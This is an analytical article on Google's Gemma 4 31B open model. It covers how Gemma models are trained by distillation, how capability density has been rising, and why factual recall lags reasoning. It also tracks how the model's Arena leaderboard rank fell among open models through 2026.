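Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens and used distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary pre-training, the model only gets credit for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

ordinary loss = −log q(next token)

In distillation, the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens:

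distillation loss = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

Here q is the student's probability for a token, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the candidate tokens i. If a text reads "The weather was cold", ordinary training teaches the model only that "cold" came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "warm" and "wet" were plausible and "Tuesday" wasn't. To limit the computation, Google sampled 256 candidates for each token, favoring the more likely ones, and treated the teacher's probability for all others as zero.

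Google also tested whether a small student model learns better from a small or a large teacher. The small teacher worked better in short training runs, but the large one worked better in long runs. A company with a very large model, such as Google with Gemini, can therefore use it to improve small models if it trains them for long enough.

After pre-training, Gemma 3 learned again from a large teacher model, one already trained as an assistant. Google then used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn high rewards more likely. The rewards came from reward models, from running the code that Gemma wrote, and from checking its mathematics against known answers.

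*Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes both stages of training only as "similar" to Gemma 3's. That makes distillation likely, but the report doesn't mention it or name a teacher. On its product page, Google describes the models as "built from Gemini 3 research and technology". That could mean Gemini 3 was the teacher, but it could also refer to shared data, methods or software.

Google hasn't published how many tokens it trained the 31B on or the proportions of different kinds of data. It says it used 10,240 chips but not how long they ran, so outsiders can't calculate the total computation. The paragraph on post-training data is almost word for word the one in the Gemma 3 report. If the training recipe is the main reason for the 31B's score, Google has left out most of what another developer would need to reproduce it.

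### How much thinking mode adds on Arena

Thinking mode is the only new part of the recipe that Google describes clearly, but Google gives no Arena score for the 31B with thinking off. The best available comparison is another company's model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the June leaderboard extract in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it scores 1458 with thinking and 1456 without, a difference of 2 ± 7 points, which is within the margin of error.

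Thinking may have a larger effect on other models. The thinking version of Kimi K2.5 was practically level with the 31B in June, but Kimi K2.5 Instant was 37 places below the 31B in November. Thinking could therefore account for anything from almost none to a substantial part of the 31B's gain.

Google achieved a similar gain between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, although neither model thinks before answering. Both are dense and have the same nominal size. The Gemma 3 report gives them Arena scores of 1220 and 1338, a gap of 118 points. A later table from Epoch AI gives 1286 and 1363, a gap of 77 points, and is probably more reliable because the Gemma 3 score in the report was preliminary. Even the smaller gap is close to the 87 points between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Better training alone can therefore produce most of such a gain, though this doesn't prove that it did so for Gemma 4.

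### Size and density within one family

In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the 122B scored 12 points more than the 27B, and the 397B scored 34 more than the 122B. The larger model would be expected to win about 52 of 100 comparisons in the first pair and about 55 in the second. The models also differ in how many parameters they use per token, with 27 billion for the 27B, 10 billion for the 122B and 17 billion for the 397B. The 122B therefore does much less arithmetic per token than the 27B but still scores slightly higher.

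If each doubling of total parameters adds a fixed number of points, and each doubling of active parameters adds another fixed number, fitting the three Qwen scores gives about 14 points for doubling the total and 13 for doubling the active count. Three models are too few to show that this holds beyond Qwen3.5, but the estimate can be tested on Gemma. It predicts that the 31B will lead the 26B by about 43 points, almost entirely because it has more active parameters.

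The dense model's actual lead at release was 11 ± 13 points, or about 51.6 wins in 100. By June it was 13 ± 11. Voters therefore probably prefer the dense model slightly, but by far less than Qwen's pattern predicts. Density may matter more on difficult problems. On Big Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the 31B scores 74.4 and the 26B scores 64.8.

A controlled experiment would train a dense and an MoE model on the same data with the same computation, and none of these comparisons does that. Google may have trained one of its two models for longer or on different data. If both imitated the same teacher model, that could also have brought their scores closer together than their designs alone would have. Alibaba's models differ in both size and design, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

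Google's 31B model leads Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by 47 points on Arena, about as much as Alibaba gained by making its own model nearly 15 times as large. The advantage doesn't carry over to the Intelligence Index, so much of it probably comes from the way Gemma answers.

### How fast small models are catching up

Models of a given size have been improving quickly for years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, measures this with capability density:

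density = size of a reference model with the same performance / actual size

A 30-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 60-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Density is relative because there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability in absolute terms. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that the highest density across 29 open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. Better data, algorithms and architecture can all contribute to higher density.

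Google released Gemma 3 almost 13 months before Gemma 4. On the trend, density should have risen about 14-fold in that time, and a model with roughly 2 billion parameters should have matched Gemma 3 27B by April 2026. Google says that E2B "roughly matches" Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. That is close to the trend if E2B counts as 2.3 billion parameters, but well short of it if all 5.1 billion stored parameters count. E2B also had the help of thinking mode. Gemma 4 therefore looks like a good model on a steep existing trend.

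The trend explains only part of the 31B's lead over much larger models. Based on the trend, a model that reached Arena six months after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as the 31B did, could match it while being about 3.5 times smaller, but the 31B is 22 times smaller by total parameters. Some of the remaining difference arises because the 31B is dense and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is very sparse, and some because extra size adds few points on Arena.

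Epoch AI measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming graphics card to match the best model of any kind. With data up to August 2025, the lag was 6 to 12 months. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, it was 6 months on the Intelligence Index, 7 on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and 12 on Arena.

The 31B's lag matches the Arena figure almost exactly. Epoch AI's table has Gemma 3 27B at 1363, nearly the same as in Google's April figures, so adding the 87-point gain puts the 31B at about 1450 on that scale. That is close to OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and is at 1447. The 31B is also about a year behind on GPQA, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 in March 2025. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

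The 31B didn't lead open models that run on a laptop for long. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best one that runs on the most expensive MacBook Pro. It lists Gemma 4 31B with an Intelligence Index score of 39, followed in May by the smaller Qwen3.6 27B with 46. Open models of all sizes have stayed fairly close to closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their lag at four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025.

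### Why facts take up more room than reasoning

A model that has learned a compact method for addition can add numbers it has never seen. But it has to store facts such as the year a particular museum opened, because no method will produce them.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives rough numbers for this. If the plausible founding years cover about five centuries, specifying the right one takes about 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training can make reasoning more compact and free some space for facts, but it can't reduce the number of bits the facts require.

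To test this, Li asked 201 models up to 1,400 questions, ranging from the capital of Norway to the research field of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open models of known size, the share of right answers closely followed the formula

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. Making a model ten times as large therefore adds about 16 percentage points.

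The next table sets some of these results beside the makers' own GPQA scores, which depend more on reasoning.

| Model | Total parameters | Factual recall | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 46.5% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25B | 45.2% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 47.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 51.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 64.7% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 73.7% | 86.0% |
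| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 74.2% | 87.6% |

Gemma 4 31B scored twice as high as Gemma 3 27B on GPQA but only half a point higher on factual recall. The formula predicts a rise of about 0.9 points from the larger size alone, so a year of better training seems to have added nothing to the model's store of rare facts. The architecture may explain this. Earlier research suggests that models store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers, and the 31B has slightly fewer feed-forward parameters than Gemma 3 27B.

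The same thing happened a generation earlier. Gemma 2 27B scored 55.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the score rose only from 9.2 to 10.0. Neither model has a thinking mode, so thinking can't be the reason the MATH score rose so much more.

Li found this pattern across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, GPQA scores rose by about 2 points a month, while factual recall rose by 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero. If recall had followed the density trend, it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar split when comparing small open models with GPT-5. Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, but both Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B were far behind GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience.

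Being dense gives the 31B no clear advantage here either. In Li's data, total parameters predict an MoE model's recall better than active parameters do, presumably because facts are spread over all the experts. The 26B is only 1.8 points behind the 31B, about what the formula predicts from its smaller total size. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 do about as much arithmetic per token as the 31B but recall far more, so their extra size helps with rare facts.

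Size doesn't completely determine how much a model knows, though. Qwen3.5-27B recalls about as much as the formula predicts for a model twice its size. Li tested it with thinking on and Gemma 4 31B apparently with thinking off, but thinking added an average of only 2.3 points across 30 models, about half of Qwen's lead over Gemma. Refusals also score the same as wrong answers, so the test can underestimate how much a cautious model knows. Google might therefore be able to fit more facts into 31 billion parameters than it has so far, but probably not enough to match a trillion-parameter model.

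## Following the rank after April 2026

Gemma 4 31B held third place among open models for five days. By mid-November it had fallen to 16th because stronger open models had arrived. Its score was still 1452, the same as on release day.

| Date in 2026 | Score | Place overall | Place among open models | Possible places among open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 1452 ± 9 | 27th | 3rd | 1st to 6th |
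| 8 April | – | 29th | 4th | – |
| 19 June | 1451 ± 8 | 43rd | 8th | 4th to 11th |
| Shortly before 18 November | 1452 ± 7 | 79th | 16th | 10th to about 22nd |
| 18 November | – | 80th | – | – |
| 22 November | – | 84th | 16th to 19th | – |

Latent Space reported the overall rank for 2 April, and the ranks for 8 April come from MUFG's list. The June row is from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, and the November rows are from Arena's text board. The last column applies Arena's rule for possible ranks to the open models alone. The ranges for April and November don't overlap, so the fall is too large to be chance variation in the votes.

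### Five days in third place

Arena added GLM-5.1, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5, to its text board on 7 April. Its weights were released the same day, so it qualified for the open list and could push the 31B down. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.1*, described the 1.51-terabyte download and its MIT licence that day. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) gives the announcement date as Wednesday 8 April, which was the date in China.

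Gemma 4 31B therefore held third place for six days, from 2 April, the date of Google's chart, to 7 April. GLM-5.1 then overtook it and ranked 15 places higher on MUFG's list of 8 April.

Five more entries had overtaken the 31B by 19 June.

| Open model | Joined the text board | Score on 19 June | Lead over the 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 1475 ± 6 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 April | 1460 ± 5 | 9 |
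| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | 23 April | 1458 ± 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 April | 1456 ± 5 | 5 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | By 14 May | 1466 ± 5 | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 (Max) | 16 June | 1471 ± 10 | 20 |

The date for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro is the day it appeared on the Arena (2026) board for coding prompts, so it may have joined earlier. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June.

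If these models started out near their June scores, Gemma 4 31B ranked fourth for about two weeks, then fell to fifth on 22 April and seventh the next day.

### The table of 19 June

In June the 31B was 43rd overall and eighth among the open models in Google's table. It had dropped from third because six new entries ranked above it, though it had also passed one older model, Kimi K2.5 Thinking. DeepSeek V4 Pro held two of the places above it, one with thinking on and one with thinking off, so the 31B was seventh if each model is counted once.

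Kimi K2.5 Thinking led the 31B by four points in April but trailed it by one in June. Kimi's score fell from 1455 to 1450, while the 31B's stayed at 1451. Gemma's June lead of 1 ± 9 points doesn't show that voters had come to prefer it. In May, Arena changed which votes it counts, which could by itself move a score by a few points.

Google's description of the 31B as the leading dense open model was probably true in June, since Qwen3.5-27B had been 47 points behind in April. But most of the strongest open models are no longer dense, so the 31B had few competitors in that category. The only other dense model in Google's table is its own Gemma 3 27B, which scored 85 points lower.

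### Telling a falling rank from a falling score

A model can lose places because voters like it less or because better models have joined the leaderboard. Comparing its score over time with those of models that were already listed helps to distinguish the two.

| The 31B's lead over | April | 19 June | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 87 | 85 | 87 |
| GLM-5 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | −4 | 1 | 2 |
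| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 7 | 11 |

The 31B's gaps to Gemma 3 27B and GLM-5 have stayed about the same, and it has gained on the other two models. Its lead over Qwen3.5-397B is now 11 ± 8 points, just large enough to count as a real difference. In April, the order of those two was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Later votes have therefore supported Google's order for that pair, although the 31B has dropped to 16th.

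GLM-5.1's score fell from 1475 in June to about 1465 in November, judging by the Z.ai entry that matches its price and maximum text length. The drop is larger than its margin of error of about seven points, so some of its lost places are due to its own lower score. MiMo V2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 stayed within a point of their June scores, so the decline was not general.

When scores aren't available, neighbouring ranks can also show why a model fell. Between 18 and 22 November, the number of models on Arena's board rose from 422 to 427 and the 31B fell from 80th to 84th. GLM-5 fell from 69th to 73rd, Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode from 82nd to 86th, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 91st to 95th. New entries above them are the obvious explanation, since all four models fell by four places.

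The 31B's score has been steady, but only about 23% of the votes behind it were cast after launch. The model had 6,130 votes in mid-November, compared with 67,009 for GLM-5.1. If the score from the newer votes alone had been 20 points lower, the overall score would have dropped by about five points, which is within the margin of error.

The 31B has also been scored on relatively few of the longer and harder prompts that Arena began counting in May. Models that Arena still shows often are scored on more of them, so part of the 31B's gain on Qwen3.5-397B could come from having missed these prompts.

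### The open models above it in November

On the mid-November leaderboard, 15 models with open licences rank above Gemma 4 31B. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 leads them with 1487 ± 4 points and is 20th overall. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1485 ± 10, based on fewer than 4,000 votes, so it could easily be the better of the two. Z.ai's best model is third among the open models with 1482 ± 5.

The 31B's open rank on 22 November is less certain because that board doesn't show licences. Four more models were above it than on 18 November. One was the closed Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth place, and the other three could have been open or closed. The 31B was therefore between 16th and 19th among open models, assuming no older models changed places with it.

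The rank also depends on which licences count as open. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each have their own licence, and Kimi K2.6 uses Moonshot's modified MIT licence. Counting only standard licences would exclude all three and put the 31B in 13th place. The same rule would have put it second in April, because Kimi K2.5 also uses the modified MIT licence.

The 31B has fallen less far behind in points than its rank suggests. The best open model led it by five points in April and by 35 in mid-November, so voters would now prefer the leader about 55 times in 100 instead of 51. That is a clear difference, but anyone who downloaded the 31B and liked its answers in April still has the same model.

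All 15 models above Gemma 4 31B come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Tencent. It was therefore still the highest-ranked American open model on the text board seven months after Arena first described it that way.

### Whether it still leads the dense models

The most serious rival of similar size is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which Arena added to the text board on 21 August. Alibaba's highest-scoring model with an open licence had 1441 ± 3 points in mid-November, so Qwen3.8-27B can't have scored higher than that. It was probably the Alibaba model with 1434 ± 5, because the one with 1441 had nearly 98,000 votes, and the much older Qwen3.5-397B is more likely to have collected that many.

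If so, the 31B led Qwen3.8-27B by 18 ± 9 points, which corresponds to winning about 53 of 100 matchups. In April it had led Qwen3.5-27B by 47 points, so Alibaba had closed more than half the gap without increasing the size of its model.

IBM's Granite 4.2 30B, which joined on 1 September, was much further behind, with 1340 ± 11 points. The 31B would be expected to win about 66 of 100 battles against it. Even Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, scored 25 points higher than Granite. On 22 November, Granite was 246th and Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, another open model of similar size, was 257th.

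A larger dense model could also overtake the 31B as the leading dense open model. The 31B very likely still held that position on the text board in November. Of the 15 open models above it, seven appear in Google's June table, all mixtures of experts with at least 744 billion parameters. The other eight include newer versions from the same makers, which are probably mixtures of experts too, but Arena's board doesn't give their designs.

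The title applies only to that board. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Qwen3.8-27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, on that index. On Arena, GLM-5.2 led it by about 41 points, which corresponds to winning about 56 of 100 comparisons. Gemma 4 31B had the opposite profile in April, when it was level with the largest open models on Arena but well behind them on the index. Qwen3.8-27B is probably a better choice than Gemma 4 31B for long tasks with tools, as its much higher place on Code Arena also suggests.

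### Lighter models and a successor

Some cheap open models now score higher than the 31B. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash joined the text board on 27 August and had 1475 ± 4 points in mid-November. Its 23-point lead over the 31B corresponds to about 53 wins in 100. Arena listed GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.02 per million input tokens and $0.07 per million output tokens, compared with $0.16 and $0.47 for the 31B.

GLM-5.3-Flash's name and low price are not reliable evidence that it is small, and Arena doesn't list parameter counts. DeepSeek V4 Flash is also among the cheapest models on the board, but it has 284 billion parameters, nine times as many as Gemma 4 31B, and uses 13 billion for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash could be built the same way, which would make it cheap to rent but far too large for a single graphics card. Its higher score would then not help someone who has only one card to run it on.

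The open models on the leaderboard whose names show that they are smaller than the 31B all scored lower. Gemma 4 26B had 1437 ± 7 points in mid-November, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, was 226th on 22 November.

Arena's changelog records no Gemma model newer than Gemma 4 31B on the text board up to 26 October. In mid-November, the 31B and the 26B were still Google's only Apache 2.0 models on the board, which did not include the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from June.

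### Citing the rank

A rank on Arena means little without a date, a board and a score. Constellation Research's *Z.ai ups ante in open-source LLMs with GLM-5.1* reported that GLM-5.1 topped the Hugging Face and Arena leaderboards "following a short run by Gemma 4". Gemma 4 had no such run on Arena's text board, where GLM-5 was the leading open model when Gemma 4 arrived. Including those details would have made the mistake easy to spot.

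The date matters most for a model like the 31B, which lost four places in four days in November. The board matters because the 31B was 84th for all text prompts but 76th for software and IT prompts. The score shows how far the model is from its neighbours, and is best given with its margin of error and the score of a familiar rival. A full citation of Google's claim would be "On 1 April 2026, Gemma 4 31B was third among open models by Arena text score, with 1451 ± 9 points, five behind GLM-5."
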